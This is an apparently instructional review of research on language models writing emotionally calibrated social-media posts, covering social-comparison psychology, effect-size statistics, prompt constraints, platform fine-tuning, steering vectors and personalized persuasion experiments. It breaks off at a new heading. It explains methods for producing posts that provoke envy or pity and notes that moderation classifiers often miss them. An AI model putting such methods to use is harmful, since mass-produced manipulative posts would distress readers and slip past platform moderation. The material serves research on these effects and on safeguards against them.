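# Emotionally Calibrated Social-Media Text Written by Language Models: Production, Effects on Readers and Safeguards

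## What affect-calibrated text is and how its effects are measured

Affect-calibrated text is written to produce a chosen emotion in its reader at a chosen strength. Advertisers and fundraisers have long written it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write it too, and on social media it takes the form of ordinary posts. Here are two invented posts about the same island.

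> The ferry to the island leaves every 40 minutes until 9 p.m. at weekends. A return ticket costs 60 yuan. The card machine at the pier often fails, so bring cash.

> Third weekend on the island this month! Had the whole beach to ourselves at sunset, grilled prawns, sand like flour, and my manager has just agreed I can work from here until August. I forget what a Monday feels like.

Either post could appear in a travel feed. The ferry post gives facts that any reader can use and describes nobody whose life a reader might envy. The beach post has a narrator with free weekends, good company and an indulgent manager. A reader commuting to work on Monday can hardly avoid comparing her own week with the narrator's, even though the post contains no explicit comparison. A writer could weaken this effect by cutting the word "third" and the remark about the manager. The post would then describe a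 nice day out, and most readers would probably feel less envy.

### The concern and its four claims

Zhao, Gu and Gu (2026), in *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible*, studied posts of this sort on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform also known as RedNote. They write that generative AI can produce "persuasive, affect-calibrated social-media text at scale" that is hard to distinguish from platform-native writing, meaning text with the length, style and conventions typical of a platform's users. They add that a model may write posts that make readers compare themselves with the poster, yet fail to recognise the same quality in everyday posts. A platform that relied on such models for moderation would then be poor at detecting the kind of distressing post that somebody could mass-produce.

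Concern about affect-calibrated text rests on four claims: models can produce it, it passes as human, it changes the people who read it, and monitoring misses it. Each claim needs its own evidence. To test production, researchers have to compare the emotion they requested with the emotion readers report. To test whether the text passes as human, they give readers or detection software a mix of human and machine posts and count the wrong guesses. They can detect a change in readers only by comparing people who read the posts with similar people who read something else. To test monitoring, they have to compare software's labels with the labels human readers gave the same posts.

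These claims can be true or false independently of each other. A post may hurt readers who all recognise it as machine-written, and one that everyone mistakes for human writing may have no emotional effect. It is also easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of conversations with GPT-4 as evidence of persuasiveness, and a benchmark of detection software as evidence that machine text is hard to identify. Neither is direct evidence of how readers feel about their own lives after reading a post. Their own evidence on that question comes from an experiment with 29 readers, and their evidence on monitoring comes from a benchmark of 13,916 labelled posts.

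### Models, prompts and classifiers

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. The model writes by repeatedly selecting a likely next word or fragment and adding it to the text. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer, usually an instruction in ordinary words, and it does not change the parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller collection of examples, such as posts from one platform, which changes the parameters so that the model's output becomes more like those examples.

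Both methods can also be used to make a model sort texts into categories. A prompted classifier is a general language model that does this by following instructions written in words. For example, Zhao and colleagues instructed GPT-5 and three other models to take the viewpoint of a typical social-media user aged 18 to 24 and give each post one of three labels. A prompted classifier needs no training on labelled examples, and a moderator can switch to a new category by rewriting the instruction.

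A supervised encoder is a smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and it returns only a label. The encoders in the Xiaohongshu study have about 102 million parameters each, and a final training run took about 22 minutes on a single graphics card. Labelling takes the most work, because a person has to read and label every training post. An encoder may do poorly on posts unlike those in its training set, so a good score on one platform is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

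### Social comparison and the emotions that follow it

The psychology behind the beach post goes back to Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1954 that people are driven to evaluate their own opinions and abilities. When they lack an objective standard, they use information about other people, as *Envy, Social Comparison, and Depression on Social Networking Sites* (Carraturo, Di Perna and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theory. A woman can find out whether she can swim a kilometre by trying, but she has no such test for whether her holidays are good, so she looks at where her friends go. Judging one's own standing in this way is called social comparison. The comparison is upward when the other person seems better off and downward when they seem worse off.

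Social media supplies plenty of material for comparison. Users have time to polish their posts and tend to report successes and hide failures, and counts of "likes" put a number on status. According to Carraturo and colleagues, envy also requires that the comparison concern something the reader cares about and that the other person resemble the reader in ways that matter. For example, a student is more likely to envy a classmate's internship than a film star's villa.

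Festinger's theory is vague in places. *Social Comparison Processes*, an encyclopedia article, repeats a 1986 verdict that the original version was a "masterpiece of ambiguity". To classify the emotions that comparison produces, researchers mostly use a typology that the psychologist Richard Smith published in 2000. It sorts them by the direction of the comparison and by the reader's reaction, which is assimilative if the reader feels good about the other person's good fortune or bad about their misfortune, and contrastive if the reader feels the opposite.

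| Group | Emotions | Example | How it feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward assimilative | Inspiration, optimism, admiration | A classmate wins a scholarship and the reader decides to apply next year | Pleasant |
| Upward contrastive | Envy, resentment, shame, depressive feelings | A classmate wins a scholarship for which the reader can no longer apply | Unpleasant |
| Downward assimilative | Pity, sympathy, fear | A friend loses her job and the reader works in the same trade | Unpleasant |
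| Downward contrastive | Pride, contempt, schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune) | A boastful rival fails an exam that the reader passed | Pleasant |

Comparing oneself with someone better off can therefore feel good, and comparing oneself with someone worse off can feel bad. According to Carraturo and colleagues, the feeling depends largely on how much control readers think they have over the gap. Another person's success inspires readers who think they can catch up and makes those who think they can't envious. Another person's misfortune can make readers who feel secure proud, while those who fear the same fate feel worry or pity. Closeness also matters, because people tend to assimilate towards those they feel close to and contrast themselves with those they don't (Tosun, Öztürk and Özdemir, 2020, *Mother to Mother*).

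In the same study, 42 Turkish mothers imagined browsing posts by mothers who seemed healthier, richer and better at parenting, and wrote down what they would feel. Some said they would envy the others' trips or feel inadequate, some doubted that the posts were true, and some reported assimilative and contrastive feelings at the same time. Nobody mentioned inspiration, optimism or admiration, the three pleasant emotions that the typology lists for upward comparison. The group was small, the reactions were imagined, and Tosun and colleagues noticed that respondents were cautious about admitting to envy. Still, the answers suggest that a writer can choose the direction of a comparison more easily than the emotion it produces.

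Direction is also different from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the words. Zhao and colleagues use three labels, which depend on whether the poster seems better off than the reader, worse off, or not clearly comparable. One of their neutral examples is an excited post about an AI app climbing the download rankings. Its tone is positive, but the success belongs to a product, so the reader has no clear comparison to make. In one of their downward examples, a woman has blocked her mother on her phone after years of control. She announces that her life has now truly begun and wishes her readers the same freedom. A program that scored only those closing lines for tone could well label the post positive, but the reader who collected it marked her as worse off.

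The direction of comparison is defined from the reader's point of view, not the poster's. Someone who complains that other people's parents are kinder is comparing herself with people who are better off, but her readers will usually be comparing themselves with someone worse off. The classifiers were also instructed to label a post neutral if its author seems about as well off as the reader, so the neutral category includes both comparisons between equals and posts that invite no comparison, such as a weather report.

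### How experiments measure the effects

Surveys alone cannot show that posts change people. Carraturo and colleagues reviewed nine studies of social comparison, envy and depression on social networks, and all nine found that the three were associated. Only two gave any evidence of which came first, and in those two depression predicted comparison and envy rather than the reverse. People who already feel low may react more strongly to glossy posts, or look at more of them.

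Random assignment deals with this problem. A computer randomly assigns readers to upward, downward or neutral posts, so their prior moods and habits don't affect which posts they see. Any difference between the groups then comes from the posts or from chance. Chance is a serious concern when groups are small, since two gloomy people in a group of ten can lower its average, so careful experimenters also take measurements before the reading starts. A cover story helps too, because participants who guess the purpose of a study may report the feelings they think the researchers want.

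The most direct measure is a rating of relative standing. After each post, the reader rates how well off the poster seems compared with herself. Suppose that on a scale from 1 (much worse off than me) to 7 (much better off), the beach post averages 5.8 and the ferry post 4.1. The beach post has then produced an upward comparison. This rating checks whether the text worked as intended, but it is weak evidence of harm, because a reader can give the poster a 7 and still feel content. Some researchers skip the rating and infer the comparison from readers' feelings. *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison* criticises studies that do this, for example by measuring envy and treating it as the comparison that caused it.

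Researchers usually measure general mood with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), introduced in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (Watson, Clark and Tellegen, 1988). It lists ten positive words, such as "enthusiastic", "proud" and "inspired", and ten negative words, such as "upset", "hostile" and "ashamed". Respondents rate how strongly they feel each one, usually "right now" in experiments, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researcher adds up the positive and negative ratings separately, so each total lies between 10 and 50. A reader who rates every positive word 3, eight negative words 1 and the other two 2 scores 30 for positive affect and 12 for negative affect.

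The two totals are only weakly related. Among 660 people, mostly students, who described their present mood for Watson and colleagues, the correlation was −0.15. Low positive affect means sadness and lethargy, while low negative affect means calm. A post can therefore make a reader less enthusiastic without upsetting her.

The same sample averaged 29.7 on positive affect, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) of 7.9, and 14.8 on negative affect, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The lowest possible score is 10, so a post designed to bring relief has little room to lower the negative average. PANAS also has no word for envy or pity, and it counts inspiration and pride toward the same total, although Smith's typology puts them in opposite corners. Experimenters who want to distinguish comparison emotions have to ask about them separately. Those questions vary in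 quality, and two of the nine studies reviewed by Carraturo and colleagues measured envy with a single question.

Raw differences on such scales are hard to compare across studies, so researchers convert them into effect sizes. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

If readers of upward posts average 17.5 on negative affect and readers of neutral posts average 14.8, with a standard deviation of 5.4 in both groups, d = 2.7 / 5.4 = 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the upward posts would report more negative affect than a randomly chosen reader of the neutral posts about 64% of the time. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and points out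 that even a d of 0.1 matters if the outcome is suicide.

Samples of fewer than 20 people inflate d somewhat, but the correction Lakens gives for this only lowers 0.50 to 0.48 for two groups of ten. The bigger problem is that small samples make d imprecise. With ten readers in each group, a measured d of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.4, which ranges from a modest effect in the opposite direction to a very large effect in the measured one.

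Where an experiment has three groups or more, researchers often report partial eta squared. It is the variation that the groups account for, divided by that variation plus whatever remains unexplained:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(residual))

SS stands for a sum of squared differences. Imagine six readers who rate their envy from 0 to 10. Two read upward posts and answer 4 and 8, two read neutral posts and answer 3 and 7, and two read downward posts and answer 2 and 6. The group averages are 6, 5 and 4. Their squared distances from the overall average of 5, counted once per reader, add up to 4. The readers' squared distances from their own group's average add up to 24. Partial eta squared is 4 / (4 + 24), or 0.14. The word "partial" matters only when an experiment varies several factors, because the formula then leaves out the variation that the other factors explain.

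The conventional thresholds for partial eta squared are 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large, so the six envious readers show a "large" effect even though their answers overlap almost completely. Carraturo and colleagues report a real experiment in which an attractive fictitious profile produced more envy than an unattractive one, with a partial eta squared of 0.22.

*Competent and compassionate, but not leading?*, a survey on the public image of nursing, warns that partial eta squared also tends to overestimate effects. The overestimate is considerable in small experiments. If three groups of ten readers see posts that have no effect, chance alone produces an average partial eta squared of about 0.07, which is above the threshold for a medium effect.

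## How a language model is made to write with a chosen emotion

### What models write when nobody asks for an emotion

A language model's writing has a tone even without instructions about emotion. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, measured this tone using posts about climate change, a subject that makes many people angry or afraid. They collected 12,200 posts from Twitter (now X) and 10,900 comments from Reddit, with the same number from each month so that no single event would dominate. They gave these texts to four models: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

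Each model had two tasks. In the reply task, it received a post without any instruction and answered as a chatbot would. In the continuation task, the prompt asked it to continue the post as its author. A supervised encoder then scored every original post and every output from 0 to 1 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral tone.

More than half of Gemma's replies to Reddit comments were neutral, whatever emotion the comment expressed. Its continuations kept the original emotion more often. About 34% of angry comments got an angry continuation and 38% of fearful comments got a fearful continuation, but only 10% of joyful comments got a joyful one. A noticeable share of comments expressing other emotions also got angry continuations.

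Across the four models, continuations generally scored higher than replies on anger and fear, and most outputs scored lower than the human originals on both. But Xu and colleagues also write that anger and fear increased in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the lower scores. The statements could both be true if more texts counted as angry while the average anger score fell, but the paper does not show this. The difference between continuations and replies is therefore better supported than any overall change from the human originals.

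The scores are a rough measure of intensity. They are the encoder's estimate of the probability that a text is angry, so a post that is clearly but only mildly angry can score high. The study also compares the model's replies with the posts they answer rather than with human replies to those posts. People often answer an angry stranger calmly too, so some of the calm may come from replying in general rather than from the model. Continuations allow a fairer comparison because the model and the human write in the same role.

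Why would models be calmer than people? Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, blame training on human preferences, which developers use to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and expresses its prediction as a number, the reward. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case the result is

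new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model used to answer rude posts angrily 40% of the time and calmly 60% of the time, and raters prefer the calm answer in 88% of comparisons. In the standard statistical model of such choices, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2. With β = 1, the angry answer keeps its weight of 0.4 while the calm one rises to 0.6 × e² = 4.43, so the model now answers angrily about 8% of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is about 1%. A preference that one rater in eight did not share has almost removed the angry answer.

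Yong and colleagues list generic reassurance, excessive hedging and too much agreement with the user as typical results. Their explanation is plausible, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues compared a model before and after preference training, and Xu and colleagues say they could not identify the cause. In the continuations, the same models wrote angrier text as soon as a short prompt gave them another role. This suggests that their calm is tied to the assistant role and that they can still write angrily.

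### Instructions drawn from real posts

Anyone who can type can therefore change a model's tone. It is harder to know what to ask for when the goal is a feeling in the reader. Zhao and colleagues looked for the answer in their collection of Xiaohongshu posts, in which readers had marked each post as upward, downward or neutral. They ran a keyword analysis, which finds the words, parts of speech and topics that are unusually frequent in one group of texts compared with another. The usual statistic is the log-likelihood:

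LL = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

O is the observed count in each group, and E is the expected count if the groups did not differ. Suppose "not" appears 300 times in the downward posts and 100 times in upward posts of the same total length. The expected count is 200 in each group, so LL = 2 × (300 × ln 1.5 + 100 × ln 0.5), or about 105. By chance alone, LL would exceed 6.6 less than 1% of the time, so "not" is a keyword of the downward posts.

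Counting keywords does not distinguish "she would not let me" from "not bad at all", so Zhao and colleagues also read each keyword in its sentence and looked for recurring kinds of story. Upward posts tended to describe an enviable life through travel, purchases and praise. Downward posts more often described conflict, and used more negation, pronouns, reported speech and passive constructions. Their narrators have little agency, meaning that things happen to them and other people decide. Such a narrator might write "I was told to be out by March" about the same event that another would describe as "I moved out in March".

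The topic also affects how readers classify a post. Readers marked 51% of travel posts as upward and 66% of posts about personal relationships as downward. But they also marked a quarter of the travel posts as downward and a fifth of the relationship posts as upward, so choosing the topic alone will often not produce the intended kind of post.

The researchers turned these findings into written constraints for GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The constraints covered length, the mix of topics, emotional vocabulary, how sentences expressed agency, and whether the narrator came off better or worse than other people. For neutral posts, they asked for practical information without personal feeling. The model wrote seven posts of each kind, 21 in all, and the researchers edited them lightly so they sounded natural. Readers generally placed the narrators above or below themselves as intended.

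We can't tell from that success how much the keyword analysis contributed. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their posts with ones written from a bare request for an enviable or pitiable post, and a model trained on millions of posts might have managed without the list of features. The topics also varied with the condition. The upward posts were about things like travel and looks, most of the downward ones were about parents, and the neutral ones covered subjects such as weather and recipes. Readers may have reacted to the topic, such as a quarrel with a mother, and hardly noticed the grammar. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to describe the same quarrel twice, once with a narrator who acts and once with one who only suffers. How much the human editing contributed is also unknown.

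The constraints also specify the direction of the emotion but not its strength. A user can ask for a "slightly" enviable post, but the word has no fixed meaning for the model, and the study did not test whether such gradations work. However, instructing the model requires no training data, special hardware or access to the model's internals.

### Further training on platform text

An instruction has to describe a style in words, but much of what makes a post sound native to a platform is hard to describe. With further training, the model learns the style from examples instead. *RedOne* (Fei Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that Xiaohongshu's engineers adapted to social media this way. They started from Qwen2.5, a family of models with freely downloadable parameters, and trained it further in three stages.

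Training began with plain text prediction on 20 billion tokens (words and word fragments), filtered and mixed from more than 100 billion collected from social platforms and the open web. The 20 billion included general text meant to preserve the model's other skills. The social-media part contained informal discussion, short comments, sarcasm and emotionally charged posts, grouped with data on how users had interacted with them. One filter assessed whether the tone was appropriate, so it may have removed some of the rawest emotional writing.

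The model then trained on worked examples of tasks, such as choosing hashtags, matching posts to searches, translating posts, playing a role and keeping a user company in an emotional conversation. The last stage was preference training. For role-play and emotional conversation, experts compared the model's answers, and judge models that agreed well with human preferences then added more preference data. This kind of training may have made general chatbots so calm, but its effect depends on which answers the judges prefer. If they prefer warm answers, the same formula makes those more probable. Developers can also take the preferences from an audience's reactions.

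On a benchmark of eight social-media tasks, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 66.9 out of 100, against 52.9 for the original Qwen model. The larger version, with 32 billion, rose from 58.9 to 69.0. The engineers also trained the small version with some stages left out:

| Training stages | Score on social-media tasks |
|---|---|
| Platform and general text only | 53.3 |
| Text, then task examples | 65.1 |
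| Text, task examples, then preferences | 66.9 |
| Task examples, then preferences, without the text stage | 65.0 |

The 20 billion tokens of text added only about two points, and most of the gain came from the task examples. This may partly reflect what the benchmark measures. Most of its tasks test comprehension, such as sorting posts by subject or picking out important words, whereas training on a platform's posts would mainly teach a model how people write there. In one example, given a post about thick-soled loafers, the original Qwen suggested a search on how to choose platform shoes, while the RedOne model suggested the name of the product, which is closer to what a shopper would type.

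The engineers also tried the model on the live platform. Users' exposure to harmful posts fell by 11% and clicks on suggested searches rose by 15%, compared with earlier models trained for single tasks. These results have little to do with emotional writing. The engineers did not test whether their model writes more moving or more convincing posts than the original model.

*RedOne 2.0* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) relied more on reinforcement learning than the original method did. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. The resulting model has 4 billion parameters and covers more than 75 tasks. It beat its 7-billion-parameter counterpart by 2.4 points on average, and training took less than half as much data as the original method. The scoring programs checked whether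 answers were correct, how close translations came to a reference, whether code ran properly and whether the format was right, but they did not score emotion. Using this method to train a model to write with a chosen emotion would require an automatic measure of that emotion, and steering experiments have found existing measures unreliable for some emotions.

### Steering vectors

Steering changes neither the prompt nor the parameters. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Texts with a similar tone tend to produce similar activations. A researcher can therefore average the activations for angry texts, subtract the average for texts with other emotions, and obtain a direction that stands for anger. This difference is the steering vector v:

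v = mean activation of the target style − mean activation of the contrasting styles

While the model is writing, the researcher adds a portion of this vector to its current activation a:

a′ = a + λv

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model writes as usual.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (3, 6) for angry texts, (4, 1) for joyful ones and (0, 3) for sad ones. The joyful and sad averages have a mean of (2, 2), so the vector for anger is (3, 6) − (2, 2) = (1, 4). If the model's activation is (2, 3) while it writes about a late train, steering with λ = 0.15 changes it to (2 + 0.15 × 1, 3 + 0.15 × 4) = (2.15, 3.6).

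The model turns its activation into a score for every possible next word. In this example, the score for "delayed" is the first number plus half the second, and the score for "disgraceful" is 1.5 times the second, minus the first. Without steering, the scores are 3.5 and 2.5, and if these are the only candidates, the model writes "disgraceful" 27% of the time. The share rises to 33% at λ = 0.15, 43% at λ = 0.35 and 73% at λ = 1. A small push hardly changes the probability of any single word but shifts the tone of a whole post. A very large push moves the activations far from any that occurred in training, and the text becomes incoherent.

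Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested whether people notice the change. They built their vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion and added them at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3, chosen because it responded better to steering than the standard version. The model wrote texts for 19 prompts, such as one asking for a comment on a customer's review of a business. For each prompt, they steered the model towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

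The researchers recruited 227 native speakers of English and excluded 37 who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast. The remaining 190, ten for each prompt, supplied more than 7,000 ratings. They scored every text from 0 to 7 on each of the six emotions and on how easy it was to understand. The table gives the average rating of the target emotion and the reliability of ten raters' combined judgement, where 1 is perfect.

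| Target emotion | No steering | λ = 0.35 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.85 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.79 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.28 |

Steering raised ratings of disgust and fear by about four points on a seven-point scale. Joy started higher because the unsteered model already sounded cheerful, and its rating peaked at 4.63 before falling at the highest strength. Steering did not change ratings of surprise, and the raters barely agreed on which texts expressed it. Even for the other emotions, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43, much lower than for groups of ten, so a setting that works on average may give many readers a different impression.

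Comprehensibility held steady up to a λ of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise. The texts with the highest emotion ratings, including the 4.86 for disgust, were therefore harder to understand. Diallo and colleagues recommend a λ of around 0.15, which makes the emotion clearly stronger and keeps the text readable. This figure applies only to their set-up, because they added the vector at all layers and the same λ has a different effect when a researcher steers only a few.

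Their summary also gives partial eta squared values of 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise, which are easy to misread. These describe how much the ratings depended on which emotion the researchers targeted. The values for the strength of steering, λ, are 0.291, 0.113 and 0.043 respectively. They understate the effect of λ on the target emotion because they average over all the texts, including joyful texts that wouldn't be expected to become more frightening as λ rises, so the average ratings in the table are a better guide.

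Readers also perceived emotions that nobody had requested. They found more disgust and sadness in texts steered towards anger, and sadness in texts steered towards fear. An automatic classifier, also used by Xu and colleagues, mostly missed this overlap. It missed much of the anger too. Steering towards anger raised its anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose above 0.5. The classifier's reported accuracy is 66%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Anyone who tuned a model by such scores alone would overestimate how precise the control is.

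### Finer control of strength

Yong and colleagues tried to separate emotion from subject matter more cleanly in the vectors. Their system, EmoVec, has the model respond to a scenario, such as a quarrel about money, once neutrally and once with a strong emotion, and compares the activations. Because both answers concern the same situation, the difference should contain more of the emotion and less of the subject. They did this for eight emotions, with 80 scenarios each, and then removed patterns that seemed to come from particular scenarios.

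One step in this cleaning is puzzling. It subtracts an emotion's average shift from each individual shift, although simpler versions of the method use that average as the steering vector. The paper describes what remains as noise from the scenarios, but then extracts the emotion's direction from it. The results suggest that the vectors work, but the published formulas do not make clear why they should.

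EmoVec adds its vector only at the last layer. The vector has a length of 1 and is multiplied by a number, α, that sets its strength, so an α of 50 cannot be compared with a λ of 0.35. For each emotion, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored the answers to 80 further scenarios from 0 to 100 on how strongly they expressed that emotion. The table shows the averages over all eight emotions.

| Model | No steering | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 50 | Gain at α = 50 |
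|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-70B | 71.3 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 20% |

The averages rise steadily, but the scores for single emotions are less consistent. Disgust in the Llama model scored 51 without steering, 62 at α = 5, 54 at α = 10 and 63 at α = 50. Trust in the largest model gained about one point up to α = 10 and was back at its starting level at α = 50. Surprise, which failed in the experiment by Diallo and colleagues, rose from 72 to 89 in the smaller Qwen model. The scenarios may explain some of this difference, because Yong and colleagues wrote each one to support its target emotion, whereas an ordinary customer review gives a commenter little to be surprised about.

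Before steering, the models averaged about 70, within the 61 to 80 range that the scoring guide defines as strong and vivid emotion. That is high for models that are supposed to be emotionally flat. The scenarios end with questions such as how the narrator feels inside, and apparently a direct question is enough to bring out a good deal of emotion.

Strong steering also changed what the answers said. In the smaller Qwen model, the similarity in meaning between steered and unsteered answers, on a standard measure where 1 means identical, fell from 0.92 at α = 5 to 0.80 at α = 50. This limits the method's use for a marketer who wants to present the same facts in a sadder tone. The emotion scores also depend on GPT-4o as the judge. Two human annotators checked a sample, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 overall but only 0.57 for sadness.

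EmoVec can also adjust the strength of the push automatically, using a small additional network that sets it according to the situation. Yong and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from mental-health consultations. In one, a user complains that every day is the same and life has become meaningless. The unsteered model offered a list of suggestions, while the steered one first acknowledged how exhausting that must feel. The smaller Qwen model's average score for emotional richness rose from 66 to 79, about the level of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the answers remained about as complete as before.

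Neither team compared steering with a plain request for more emotion. The comparison matters because EmoVec's vectors come from answers that the models wrote when instructed to be vividly emotional, so the models could already write that way without steering. Steering lets users set the strength of an emotion at many levels, which words like "slightly" and "very" may not do. But it requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use it only on models whose parameters they can download, whereas an instruction works in any chatbot.

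### Emotion in the text and emotion in the reader

Diallo and colleagues told their raters to judge the emotion a text conveyed, not the emotion they felt while reading it. GPT-4o likewise scored how strongly an answer expressed an emotion, and Xu and colleagues' classifier used only the words. All these results concern the narrator's apparent feelings.

A reader's feelings can differ from the narrator's. A joyful beach post probably makes a commuter envious, for example. Sometimes they share an emotion, as when a frightened post about contaminated tap water frightens the neighbours. If steering raises the joy in a post from 3 to 4, readers might feel more envy, more inspiration or no different, but neither steering study measured this.

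A vector built by averaging the activations of envious texts would make the model write as an envious narrator. Such a narrator complains about what others have, which mostly invites readers to compare themselves with someone worse off, whereas envy comes from comparison with someone better off. A vector for the reader's envy would have to come from texts sorted by how readers reacted to them. Zhao and colleagues had labels close to this, since their readers had marked who seemed better or worse off, but they used them to write instructions. They also asked the readers of their 21 posts about their own feelings, but they varied only the direction of the comparison, so their experiment leaves open whether a model can produce a chosen amount of envy or pity.

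## How posts are fitted to an audience and produced in volume

The effect of a post depends partly on who reads it. An office worker may envy the narrator of the beach post, while a pensioner who lives on the island may feel no envy. A writer who wants a particular reaction therefore needs to know something about the readers. A user can give a language model this information by describing the readers in the prompt or by training the model on what earlier readers liked.

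### Describing the reader to the model

Marketers have long adapted messages to the recipient's age, politics or personality, which is known as personalization or microtargeting. Previously, a person had to write each version. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write the messages. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, messages that matched the recipient's psychological profile had more influence than messages that did not.

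The best-known later test, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people debate live online for about ten minutes, with either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

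When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such data. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that when one debater is more persuasive than the other, it is GPT-4 in 1.81 / 2.81, or 64%, of cases. The 81% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

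The 81% also combines the effects of GPT-4 and the personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could be due to chance. The data seem to have raised the odds by a further 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The original article reported this further increase as statistically significant, but the calculation contained an error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 and gave a confidence interval from −3% to 128%. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization helped.

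A debate also differs from a post in that the opponent can respond to what the participant has just written. GPT-4 argued mainly with logic and facts, while the human debaters told more stories and expressed more support. Its style was much the same with and without the personal data. The experiment is therefore evidence about opinions in conversation, but only weak evidence about single posts meant to evoke a feeling. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* cites research in which adapting single political messages to the reader's demographics may have added little, and suggests that personalization may achieve more in a conversation.

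Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested posts in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six appeals for cancer charities, laid out like posts on X. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, wrote three of them, and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, one aimed at people like the participant and one aimed at people unlike the participant. The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. An older, right-wing, religious man might therefore see an appeal aimed at young, left-wing women with no religion, a mismatch the researchers called false personalization.

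Participants could like or dislike each post, and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5's posts drew more engagement than the human ones (d = 0.20). The table shows average engagement in the second experiment, where a like counted as 1, a neutral response as 0 and a dislike as −1.

| Version | Written by GPT-4.5 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
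| Generic | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Personalized | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Falsely personalized | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Personalization added almost nothing to the model's posts, which averaged 0.68 with it and 0.65 without it, a difference within the range of chance. Posts personalized to a false profile averaged only 0.46. If a sender guesses each reader's profile correctly with probability p, personalized posts average 0.68p + 0.46(1 − p), which exceeds the generic 0.65 only if p is above about 0.86. The real threshold is probably lower, because the false profiles in the experiment were wrong on nearly every attribute, and an ordinary mistake might involve only one. Still, a sender with poor data about an audience would have done better to send everyone the same post.

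The results for money were more favourable to personalization. In the second experiment, personalized appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, counting human and model posts together, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post. The first experiment found no such advantage. Caffier and colleagues let the writers use emotional language, but they asked participants how persuasive the posts were, not what they felt. It is therefore still unknown whether a model can use a reader's profile to produce more pity or more envy.

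Personalization also depends on how the text is delivered. An advertiser can choose who sees each version of an ad, and the sender of a private message can write for one person. Anyone can see a public post, so its author can only fit it to the typical reader of a community or hashtag. A record of what the community has liked may therefore be more useful than data about individuals.

### Training on what audiences liked

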